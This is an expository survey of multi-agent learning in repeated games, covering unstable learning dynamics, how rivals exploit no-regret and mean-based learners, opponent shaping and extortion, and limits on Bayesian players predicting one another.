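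Letcher and colleagues instead add a correction computed from the antisymmetric part of the matrix. In the opening example, the correction points straight at the equilibrium, and at full weight it shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.91 per step. In their tests, it worked over a wider range of step sizes than optimism did. But each player needs the slope of the other's loss to compute it, which is easy to provide when one engineer trains both networks, but a real rival would keep it private.

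In the opening example, smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.1, a full circle takes 63 steps and increases the distance from the equilibrium by 37%. With a step size of 0.01, it takes 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%. When the symmetric part of the matrix pulls the players inwards, smaller steps make them converge, but learning is slow.

In the traffic game, small enough steps always make play stable. The standard form of multiplicative weights divides payoffs by the largest possible payoff, which would keep $a$ low enough for stability at any ordinary learning speed. Piliouras and colleagues reply that drivers would have to know how bad the worst possible jam could be, and would then hardly react to normal delays. With $a=0.1$, drivers halve the imbalance about every 27 days when $p=4$, but only every 710 days when $p=10$. How serious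 the instability is in practice therefore depends on how strongly real learners react, which the theory does not specify.

Faster forgetting also stabilises learning, as in the random games, but it changes what the players learn. In experience-weighted attraction, once learning settles, a player's score for each action equals that action's average payoff divided by $\alpha$. An action that pays $d$ more than another is then only $e^{\beta d/\alpha}$ times as likely to be chosen, so players keep choosing worse actions some of the time and generally do not reach a Nash equilibrium.

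### Evidence from current AI systems

Most of this evidence comes from small games and simple algorithms. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. They list milder instabilities, including auction bidding programs whose learning fails to converge, which a later section covers. They also note that chaos is rigorously defined only for deterministic systems, while most deployed models choose their outputs partly at random.

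The closest evidence since then appears to come from committees of language models. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five models discuss a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose among three options. They ran the models fully deterministically, so repeating a run gave an identical result. When they changed only the question's wording or formatting, and not its meaning, the committees' preferences moved further apart over the rounds and often led to a different final decision.

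Committees of commercial models also gave different results when the researchers repeated the same run at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In one scenario, when all five members were the same model, the gap between runs grew about 2% a round, or by roughly half over the 17 rounds measured. When the models differed, it grew about 10% a round, or roughly fivefold overall. Repeated runs diverged more slowly when the committee could see fewer past arguments.

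Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. The growth rates come from a short discussion, and preferences among three options cannot keep moving apart for long. The models also were not competing, and their weights did not change.

A follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), examined where such differences begin by disturbing the internal state of a small open model at single points in its output. Where the model's top two candidates for the next token (a word or word fragment) were nearly tied, the text changed within ten more tokens in 12% of trials. Where the top candidate was well ahead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials. Of the 15 altered discussions run to the end, three reached a different decision. This shows how a small difference can enter a discussion and spread, but it is not evidence of chaos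 either.

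## How a rival can exploit a known learning rule

Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and gradient steps all turn the history of play into probabilities for the next move, so each is a strategy for the repeated game. A rival who knows the rule and has seen the same history can calculate the same probabilities. If the learner randomises, the rival cannot be sure which action it will draw, but still knows how likely each action is.

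The players in the previous section did not exploit a known learning rule. A rival who does so chooses each move both for its immediate payoff and for its effect on what the learner does next. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards whichever side has worked best against a particular kicker. If the kicker knows this, she chooses each shot partly for its chance of scoring now and partly for where it will make the goalkeeper lean next time.

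### What a rival gains by committing first

The *Stackelberg value* of a game is the most an agent can earn by committing first to a policy, possibly a random one, to which the other best-responds. In this example, each cell gives the rival's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Learner: left | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|
| Rival: up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Rival: down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The rival earns more from up than from down whatever the learner plays, so in the only Nash equilibrium the rival plays up, the learner plays left and both earn 1. If the rival could commit to down, the learner would reply with right and the rival would earn 2. The rival would do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, playing down slightly more than half the time. Right would still be the learner's best response, and the rival would earn just under its Stackelberg value of 2.5.

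Against a no-regret learner, the rival doesn't need a binding commitment, because playing the same strategy over many rounds has the same effect. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a rival who knows the game can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any such learner. The main condition is that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mix of its other actions. The rival chooses a mix of its own actions that makes the reply it wants the learner's only best response, and plays that mix in every round. Every other reply then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can't make many of them.

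In the example, suppose the rival plays up 49% of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.02 more per round than left. Over a million rounds, multiplicative weights guarantees a regret below about 1,665, so the learner plays left in at most about 83,000 rounds on average. The rival therefore averages at least 2.32 per round.

Deng and colleagues also found three cases in which the rival cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. One is any game where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, because the learner's regret guarantee then directly limits the rival's payoff. Another is any learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where such a learner chose a given action, that action was close to a best response to the rival's average play in those rounds. The rival therefore earned no more in those rounds than it could have by committing to that average.

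The remaining case is a learner with only two actions, like the one in the example. Its only swaps are to replace left with right, right with left, or both at once. The gain from the double swap is the sum of the gains from the two single swaps, so a learner with no external regret also has no swap regret.

### Half the rounds one way, half the other

With three or more actions, many standard algorithms are open to a worse kind of exploitation. A *mean-based* learner mostly plays whatever has earned the most on average so far. Let $U_t(a)$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned in the first $t$ of $T$ rounds. A learner is mean-based if, for some small number $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows,

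$$U_t(a)<U_t(b)-\gamma T\quad\text{implies that it plays } a \text{ with probability at most } \gamma$$

for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$. Common versions of multiplicative weights and Exp3 are mean-based. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which a rival earns far more than its Stackelberg value against all such learners:

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
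| Rival: top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival: bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival's only positive payoff comes from playing bottom against right. If it commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers middle and the rival loses 2 a round. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, the rival averages at most zero, whatever the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

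Hartline considers a rival who plays top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, with ties broken in the rival's favor.

| Rounds | Rival plays | Learner plays | Totals for left, middle, right afterwards | Rival earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Top | Left | 5, −50, 0 | 0 | 5 |
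| 51–55 | Bottom | Left | 0, −45, 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 56–100 | Bottom | Right | −45, 0, 0 | 90 | 0 |

The rival earns nothing in the first 50 rounds, but they leave middle 50 points behind right. From round 51 onwards, the rival plays bottom and middle is the correct reply, but middle needs the whole second half to catch up. Until it does, the learner plays right and the rival earns 2 a round. The learner ends with a total of zero, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so its external regret is also zero.

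Multiplicative weights shifts between actions more gradually and would barely prefer left after 50 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, at the step size that gives its usual regret bound, the same plan earns the rival about 0.6 a round. With more rounds and a smaller payoff in place of the 0.1, the rival's average payoff approaches 1.

The mistake shows up in the learner's swap regret, which is 45 because the learner would have earned 1 more in each of the last 45 rounds by playing middle instead of right. Hartline's no-swap-regret algorithm keeps a separate record for each of its actions. When it moves to right, the record for right contains almost only the rival's bottom moves, so middle soon looks better and the rival starts losing 2 a round.

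This protection can take a long time to work, and Hartline's bound on swap regret is about $\sqrt k$ times the bound on external regret for a learner with $k$ actions. In another of his examples, the learner's mistake lowers its own payoff by only, say, 0.01 but raises the rival's by 1. A learner whose swap regret has fallen to 0.005 a round could still be making that mistake half the time, and the rival would gain 0.5 a round in a game where its Stackelberg value is zero.

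In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) proved that in almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed choices, if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one would earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg policy. Matching pennies is an exception, because committing first gains nothing in a zero-sum game.

### Selling to a learning buyer

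This line of work began in 2018, when Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg studied a seller who auctions one item to the same buyer in every round. The buyer's value for the item is drawn anew each round, and the buyer learns how to bid. The seller's Stackelberg value is the revenue from the best single-round auction. Hartline reports their finding that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full surplus, which is everything the item is worth to the buyer.

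For example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best fixed price is 0.5, which sells half the time and earns the seller an average of 0.25 a round. A seller who captures the full surplus earns an average of 0.5 a round, twice as much, and leaves the buyer with nothing on average. Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret algorithm for the buyer that limits the seller to the single-round optimum.

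The auction's rules also matter. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two bidders, one of them a mean-based learner. The other bidder cannot beat its own Stackelberg value if the learner's value for the item is fixed and public, but sometimes can, by a large margin, if the learner's value is private and changes each round.

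Private information also weakens the swap-regret defence, because the learner must make a separate choice for each private value it might have. Mansour and colleagues showed in 2022 that a stronger condition, *no polytope swap regret*, protects the learner in all such games. Conversely, Rubinstein and Zhao proved that if an algorithm lacks this property in some game where no private value is vanishingly rare, a rival can get more than its Stackelberg value against that algorithm in another game.

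### What the rival has to know and compute

These results assume that the rival knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, constructed two games that differ only in those payoffs. If the rival doesn't know which game it is playing, then whatever method it uses, some no-regret learner keeps it well below its Stackelberg value in one of them. Such a learner can use some of its permitted regret on moves that stop the rival from working out the learner's payoffs.

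Steering becomes possible again when the rival knows something about the learner's update rule. Zhang and colleagues give two cases. In the first, the learner has two actions and always adjusts its policy in a direction that improves its payoff. In the second, the learner uses a known type of gradient step with known step sizes. The rival first experiments to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a mix of actions. It keeps that mix some distance from the point where the learner would switch replies, in case the estimates are slightly wrong.

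A rival may need a very long time to find the Stackelberg policy by experimenting. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the number of rounds required grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. A mean-based learner reacts slowly, which makes it exploitable but also means the rival takes longer to discover its best responses.

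An accurate simulator of the learner can greatly reduce the number of rounds a rival needs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a good enough simulator, a polynomial number of rounds is enough in a large set of games. But a rival that relies on a possibly wrong prediction of the learner's payoffs generally cannot guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is good and low regret when it is bad.

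Even a rival who knows everything about the learner still has to find the best plan. Deng and colleagues describe this as a steering problem, in which the learner's position is the running total of payoffs for each of its actions. Each of the rival's moves shifts that position, which determines how the learner replies. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best sequence of moves.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) proves that finding the rival's best plan is computationally hard against a wide range of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, even if the rival may randomise. An earlier result covered only multiplicative weights and rivals that don't randomise. The new proof encodes in the game the hard problem of finding the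 largest set of points in a network with no two linked. The rival must prepare each point before collecting a reward from it, and preparing two linked points triggers replies from the learner that limit the reward.

This protects learners only from the best possible exploitation. A plan like the one in the 100-round game takes almost no computation and is still very profitable.

### Extra profit in zero-sum games

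In a zero-sum game, the rival can easily approximate its best plan by best-responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff then falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret bound. The same bound limits how much the rival can earn above the game's equilibrium value, so this extra profit per round shrinks toward zero in a long game, although the total can keep growing.

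Matching pennies shows where this profit comes from. Suppose the learner wins if the coins match and runs multiplicative weights at the recommended step size for 10,000 rounds, while the rival alternates heads and tails. After each head, the learner becomes slightly more likely to play heads, so the rival wins slightly more than half the time when it plays tails next. That tail returns the learner to even odds, and the cycle repeats. The rival earns an average of about 0.004 in every second round, or about 21 in total. Over a million rounds, with the smaller step size recommended for that length, it would earn about 208.

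In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) found two ways for a rival to profit from a broad family of learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. If some of the learner's actions are bad replies to the rival's equilibrium policy, the rival can play that policy throughout and profit until the learner stops using those actions. With $N$ such actions and step size $\eta$, this earns an amount proportional to $N/\eta$. Matching pennies has no such actions, since heads and tails do equally well against an even mix, so the rival has to keep the learner's strategy changing instead. Over $T$ rounds, this second method earns at least an amount proportional to $\eta T$, and it works in almost all randomly generated games.

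A smaller step size increases the learner's loss to the first method but reduces its loss to the second. The best compromise is a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, which still results in a total loss of order $\sqrt T$.

Real learners often have noisy data and reduce their step sizes over time. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, under fairly general conditions, this keeps a rival's total extra profit from repeating one policy below a constant, however long the game lasts. Alternating between policies still works if the learner remains responsive enough. Noise can also help a rival, because it may leave the learner favouring, on average, some of its equally good replies over others. A rival who knows the update rule and can estimate this tendency can again earn a total extra profit of order $\sqrt T$, provided that some policy beats the tendency.

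### Building the rival's next update into learning

The rivals described so far plan in advance against a learner they understand. *Opponent shaping* gives similar foresight to an agent that is itself learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known early method, LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. The first agent updates in three steps:

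1. It predicts the other agent's next gradient step, $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$.
2. It estimates its own return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$.
3. It moves its own parameters to raise this estimate, taking into account that $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$.

With a step size of $\delta$, the update is

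$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

An ordinary (or *naive*) learner uses only the first two terms. The last term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the other's policy by how much the agent can influence that change.

In the game from the previous section where one player minimises $xy$ and the other maximises it, the extra term pulls each player's number towards zero. With $\delta=\eta=0.1$, the numbers spiral inward instead of outward, and the spiral shrinks by about 0.5% a step. Foerster and colleagues found a similar effect in repeated matching pennies, where pairs of LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of runs and pairs of naive learners never did.

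Their main result was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players received −1 if they cooperated and −2 if they defected, while a lone defector received 0 and its victim −3. The agents could react only to the previous round. Average returns per round were:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
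| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Naive learners ended up defecting, while LOLA agents usually learned to play tit-for-tat. An agent did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its opponent used. A second-order agent, which assumed its opponent was using LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did.

These agents had direct access to each other's parameters, which a real rival would not give. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate the other player's policy from its behaviour, in a game where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. LOLA agents with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those without it. Naive learners took coins of either colour.

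LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA agents can also move away from a stable solution they have reached. Later methods fixed some of these problems. COLA makes the two agents' assumptions consistent, and *LOQA* (2024) describes another method, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a simpler look-ahead rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

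Other researchers dropped the explicit formula and trained an agent over a period long enough to include many of its opponent's updates. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, and each averaged 1 point a round. A shaping agent averaged 3.96 and held its opponent to 0.1. It cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that still kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation further by gradual steps. A no-regret learner could not average so little for long, because always defecting would have earned it at least 1 point a round.

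### When shaping leads to cooperation and when to extortion

In 2012 Press and Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can *extort* an opponent who adapts. The extorter makes cooperation the opponent's best response but keeps most of the gains. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
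|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

An opponent who always defects against this strategy soon earns 1 a round, while one who always cooperates earns about 1.91, so a learner that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff will learn to cooperate. The extorter then earns about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. But two extorters who play each other eventually defect in the same round, and from then on both always defect and earn 1 a round.

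Extortion therefore works when one side shapes the other's learning and the other only adapts. When both sides try it, each has a reason to become more generous. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can go through this process without a formula like LOLA's. The agents were small neural networks with memory that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with randomly chosen reactions to the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced.

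To do well against so many opponents, an agent had to work out during the game whom it was playing and adapt without changing its weights. This *in-context* learning made the agents exploitable in the same way as a naive learner. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and their weight updates reinforced the change.

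Agents trained in the mixed population ended up cooperating, while those that trained only against each other, or knew from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting. In both of the latter cases, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt during a game, so their opponents had no adaptation to shape.

Cooperation was less secure when pairs of extorters were trained with a standard algorithm. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Both sides could also gain by cooperating in this game. In matching pennies they can't, and the best shaping can do for two equally capable agents is bring them to the equilibrium. Cooperation between learners can also harm everybody else. When the learners are competing sellers, it raises prices, as a later section discusses.

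## Whether a learner can predict a rival that is predicting it

A rival exploits a known learning rule by predicting the learner's moves. The learner can try to predict the rival too, but the rival's next move depends on what she expects the learner to do, which depends on what the learner expects of her. Learning methods differ in how much of this loop they take into account.

### Five ways to treat another agent

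Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with another agent's changing behaviour. In matching pennies, a learner that wins when the coins match might see its rival show heads in 70 of 100 rounds.

| Approach | What the learner does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Assumes the rival will not change and plays heads | The rival switches to tails |
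| Forget | Relies on recent rounds | It always reacts late |
| Respond to a target | Prepares for one kind of rival, such as one who always does the most damage, and so mixes evenly | It gains nothing from a weaker rival |
| Learn a model | Works out the rival's current strategy and stores it in case it returns | It expects rare changes and a rival who does not reason about the learner |
| Theory of mind | Reasons that the rival expects heads and will show tails, so plays tails | The rival may reason further, or not at all |

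With theory of mind, it is hard to know how many steps ahead to reason. Suppose a rival always shows heads out of habit. A learner who notices this plays heads to match it. A rival who foresees that plays tails, a learner who foresees the tails plays tails too, and a rival who foresees that goes back to heads. A learner exactly one step ahead of its rival wins every round, but a learner one step behind or three steps ahead loses every round.

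Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that the designer has to specify the habits at the lowest level of reasoning, and that finding the best policy can take a lot of computation. Most of these methods also assume a rival that does not learn. Of the seven theory-of-mind entries in their survey, five are for opponents that never adapt and two are for opponents that adapt slowly.

### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

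*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) avoids the question of how many steps to reason by giving players beliefs about their rivals' whole strategies. A strategy here gives the probability of each move after every possible history, so a learning rule counts as one strategy.

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves, know their own payoffs and discount later rounds. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the others might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. The model also assumes a *grain of truth*, which in its simplest form means that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under these conditions the players eventually predict future play accurately and come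 close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A learner can come to predict its rival even if it initially gives the rival's true strategy only a small positive probability. Suppose the learner considers 1,000 strategies equally likely, and the rival is using one of them that involves no randomness. After each round, Bayes' rule divides the true strategy's weight by the probability the learner had given to the rival's actual move. The weight therefore never falls, and it more than doubles whenever that probability was below 50%. Since the weight starts at 0.001 and cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts. The argument does not require the rival to be stationary. If the rival randomises, a similar limit applies to the total error in the learner's forecast probabilities.

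Once all players' forecasts are nearly right and they all best-respond to them, play must be close to an equilibrium. However, the forecasts are reliable only for the course the game actually takes, and may be wrong about how a rival would have reacted to different moves. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that the condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium in long but finite games.

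Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example where the condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. The players either cooperate forever or, from some round on, defect forever.

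The example fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible. A player's best response can then be to cooperate first after a run of defections, in case the other player cooperates in return. No strategy on the list does this, so neither player's beliefs include the other's best response.

### A forecast that the rival can compute

Matching pennies shows why the condition is so hard to meet. If the learner's program is deterministic, the rival can run a copy of it, see which side of the coin it predicts the rival will show, and show the other side. The rival only has to add that last step to the learner's program, so a more sophisticated forecast does not help if the rival can compute it too.

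A Bayesian learner cannot have this rival's strategy on its list of possible strategies. If she always shows the side that the learner considers less likely, the learner never gives her move more than a 50% chance. If her strategy were on the list, its probability would therefore at least double every round. Starting from 0.001, for example, it would pass 1 in the tenth round, which is impossible. Adding her strategy to the list changes the learner's forecasts, and a rival who contradicts the new forecasts is using a different strategy, which is also missing from the list.

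The same thing happens when both players care only about their own results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two players who each add the other's best response to their beliefs. The new beliefs change both best responses, so each player has to add the other's new one, and so on. This process ends only if the set of strategies already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

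Many natural beliefs fail this test. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe players who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After seeing 70 heads in 100 rounds, a learner who started with no opinion puts the chance of heads at about 70% and plays heads for certain. Its rival reasons the same way. So both play one side for certain in almost every round and switch as their estimates change, although each is convinced that the other is tossing a biased coin.

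Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved a general version. In many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs meet a diversity condition called neutrality and both play best responses, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. His later paper, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), shows that for a large class of two-player games, no beliefs have all three of these properties:

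- **Learnability:** the players learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity:** the set of strategies that each considers possible is rich enough.
- **Consistency:** the strategies that each considers possible include a best response of the other player.

This does not rule out successful prediction. Two players who both expect and play a particular equilibrium predict each other perfectly, but their expectations already matched before the game began. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) objects that players need to be able to learn only each other's optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. It shows that beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games covered by Nachbar's result, including coordination games.

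### Private payoffs and exact optimisation

Nachbar's theorems restrict the players' beliefs, so a cleverer choice of beliefs might still succeed. Foster and Young allow any beliefs and any way of updating them, and prove that prediction still fails in some games. Their assumptions are:

- Two players repeat a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix over all their actions.
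- Before play begins, a random draw from a continuous range changes every payoff slightly. Each player sees only its own payoffs.
- Each player maximises its expected discounted payoff exactly, given its forecasts.
- The players base their forecasts only on the moves they observe and on what everybody knows about the random draw.

If the changes to the payoffs are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts does not shrink to zero. Play also does not come close to equilibrium.

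The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player is certain to show heads, an opponent who forecasts this correctly is also certain to show one particular side. But matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so the two players' forecasts cannot both be right. Both can therefore forecast accurately only if at least one of them randomises.

A player who maximises exactly will randomise between heads and tails only if both have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose matching on heads pays the learner 1.03 instead of 1. Heads and tails are then equally good only if the learner's forecast probability of heads is exactly 200/403, or about 0.496. By any given round, only finitely many histories of play are possible, so the learner could have made only finitely many forecasts. If the payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the chance that one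 of those forecasts makes heads and tails equally good is zero. The proof for patient players is harder, because they can also react to each other's past moves without randomising.

Foster and Young's result is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Together they imply that for almost all payoffs in these games, at least one player's beliefs lack the grain of truth. The players' average behaviour can still look like an equilibrium to an outsider, as it does under fictitious play in matching pennies.

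### Learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

A rival's payoffs are usually private, and most learning rules don't use them. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments depend only on everybody's current strategies and that player's own payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their proof doesn't require players to forecast or optimise, so the obstacle is purely one of information.

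One of their examples is a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three mix evenly. The proof that an uncoupled rule cannot settle there has four steps:

1. In equilibrium, player 1's mix has to leave player 3 indifferent, so it depends on player 3's payoffs.
2. Suppose player 1 shows heads 51% of the time and the others 50%. With slightly different payoffs for player 3, this would be the equilibrium, and player 1 would have to stay there.
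3. Player 1's rule does not use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay there in the original game. By symmetry, no player corrects a small error of its own while the others are at equilibrium.
4. Consider the matrix that records how each player's rate of adjustment responds to each player's strategy. Its diagonal entries, which measure this self-correction, are all zero. They would have to add up to a negative number for play to return to the equilibrium from every nearby point.

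The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current strategies. It also requires play that starts near the equilibrium to converge to it exponentially fast. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where a player's own payoffs carry information about the other's. The theorem therefore does not apply to two strict rivals, and matters more for mixed-motive games and larger groups. Uncoupled rules can also reach the set of correlated equilibria in every game.

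Memory and randomness also help. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if a game has an equilibrium in fixed choices, players who experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds can find one with certainty.

### Randomising and accepting slightly less than the best

Randomising protects a learner from a rival that runs a copy of its program, but Foster and Young's players can randomise only if they are exactly indifferent between their actions.

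Players who accept slightly less than the best possible payoff have more strategies open to them. In the game where matching on heads earns 1.03, if the rival mixes evenly between heads and tails, the learner earns 0.015 a round on average from heads and nothing from tails. Mixing evenly therefore earns the learner 0.0075 a round less than always playing heads. If both players tolerate a loss of this size, both can mix evenly and correctly forecast that the other will too. Foster and Young's theorem therefore depends heavily on perfect rationality, which no real learner has.

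*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper, builds a learning method on this idea. Each player holds one hypothesis about its opponents' strategies, plays a nearly best reply to it, and frequently tests it against their recent moves. When the hypothesis fails, the player adopts a new one. Hart and Mas-Colell cite this work as a case where uncoupled players are close to Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

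A learner could also give up complete models of its rival. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world's behaviour. The learner could then believe that its rival shows heads at least 60% of the time on even-numbered rounds, without any view of the other rounds.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

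Leike and colleagues kept exact optimisation and looked for a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. Given a program, an input and a number $p$, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability above $p$. For a program that always finishes, it must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

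This freedom solves the problem of a program that contradicts the forecast about it. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

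Programs that can consult the oracle can carry out every ordinary computable strategy. They can also carry out best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the strategies available to such programs, so the set of strategies does not have to keep growing to include those responses. A player using one of these best responses asks the oracle which of two actions is better, and randomises only if they are equally good. In a matching-pennies equilibrium, the two actions are equally good, and the oracle's random answers lead the player to choose each one half the time.

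No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce guesses that converge on one, but it can't calculate how close its current guess is.

Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian players may fail if they must also learn which game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Each believes that if it departs from its pattern, it will probably never earn anything again. Neither tests this belief, so the player who wins when the coins differ keeps losing two rounds in three.

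*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to correct such pessimistic beliefs. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such players may still end up defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

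Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game. They supplied the proof that Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole oracle-based set eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

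This does not contradict Foster and Young. Wyeth and colleagues assume payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a draw from a continuous range produces one with probability zero. Every payoff stored in a real computer is computable, but the rival may give very little weight to a payoff with many digits, and could then take a long time to learn to predict the player who has it.

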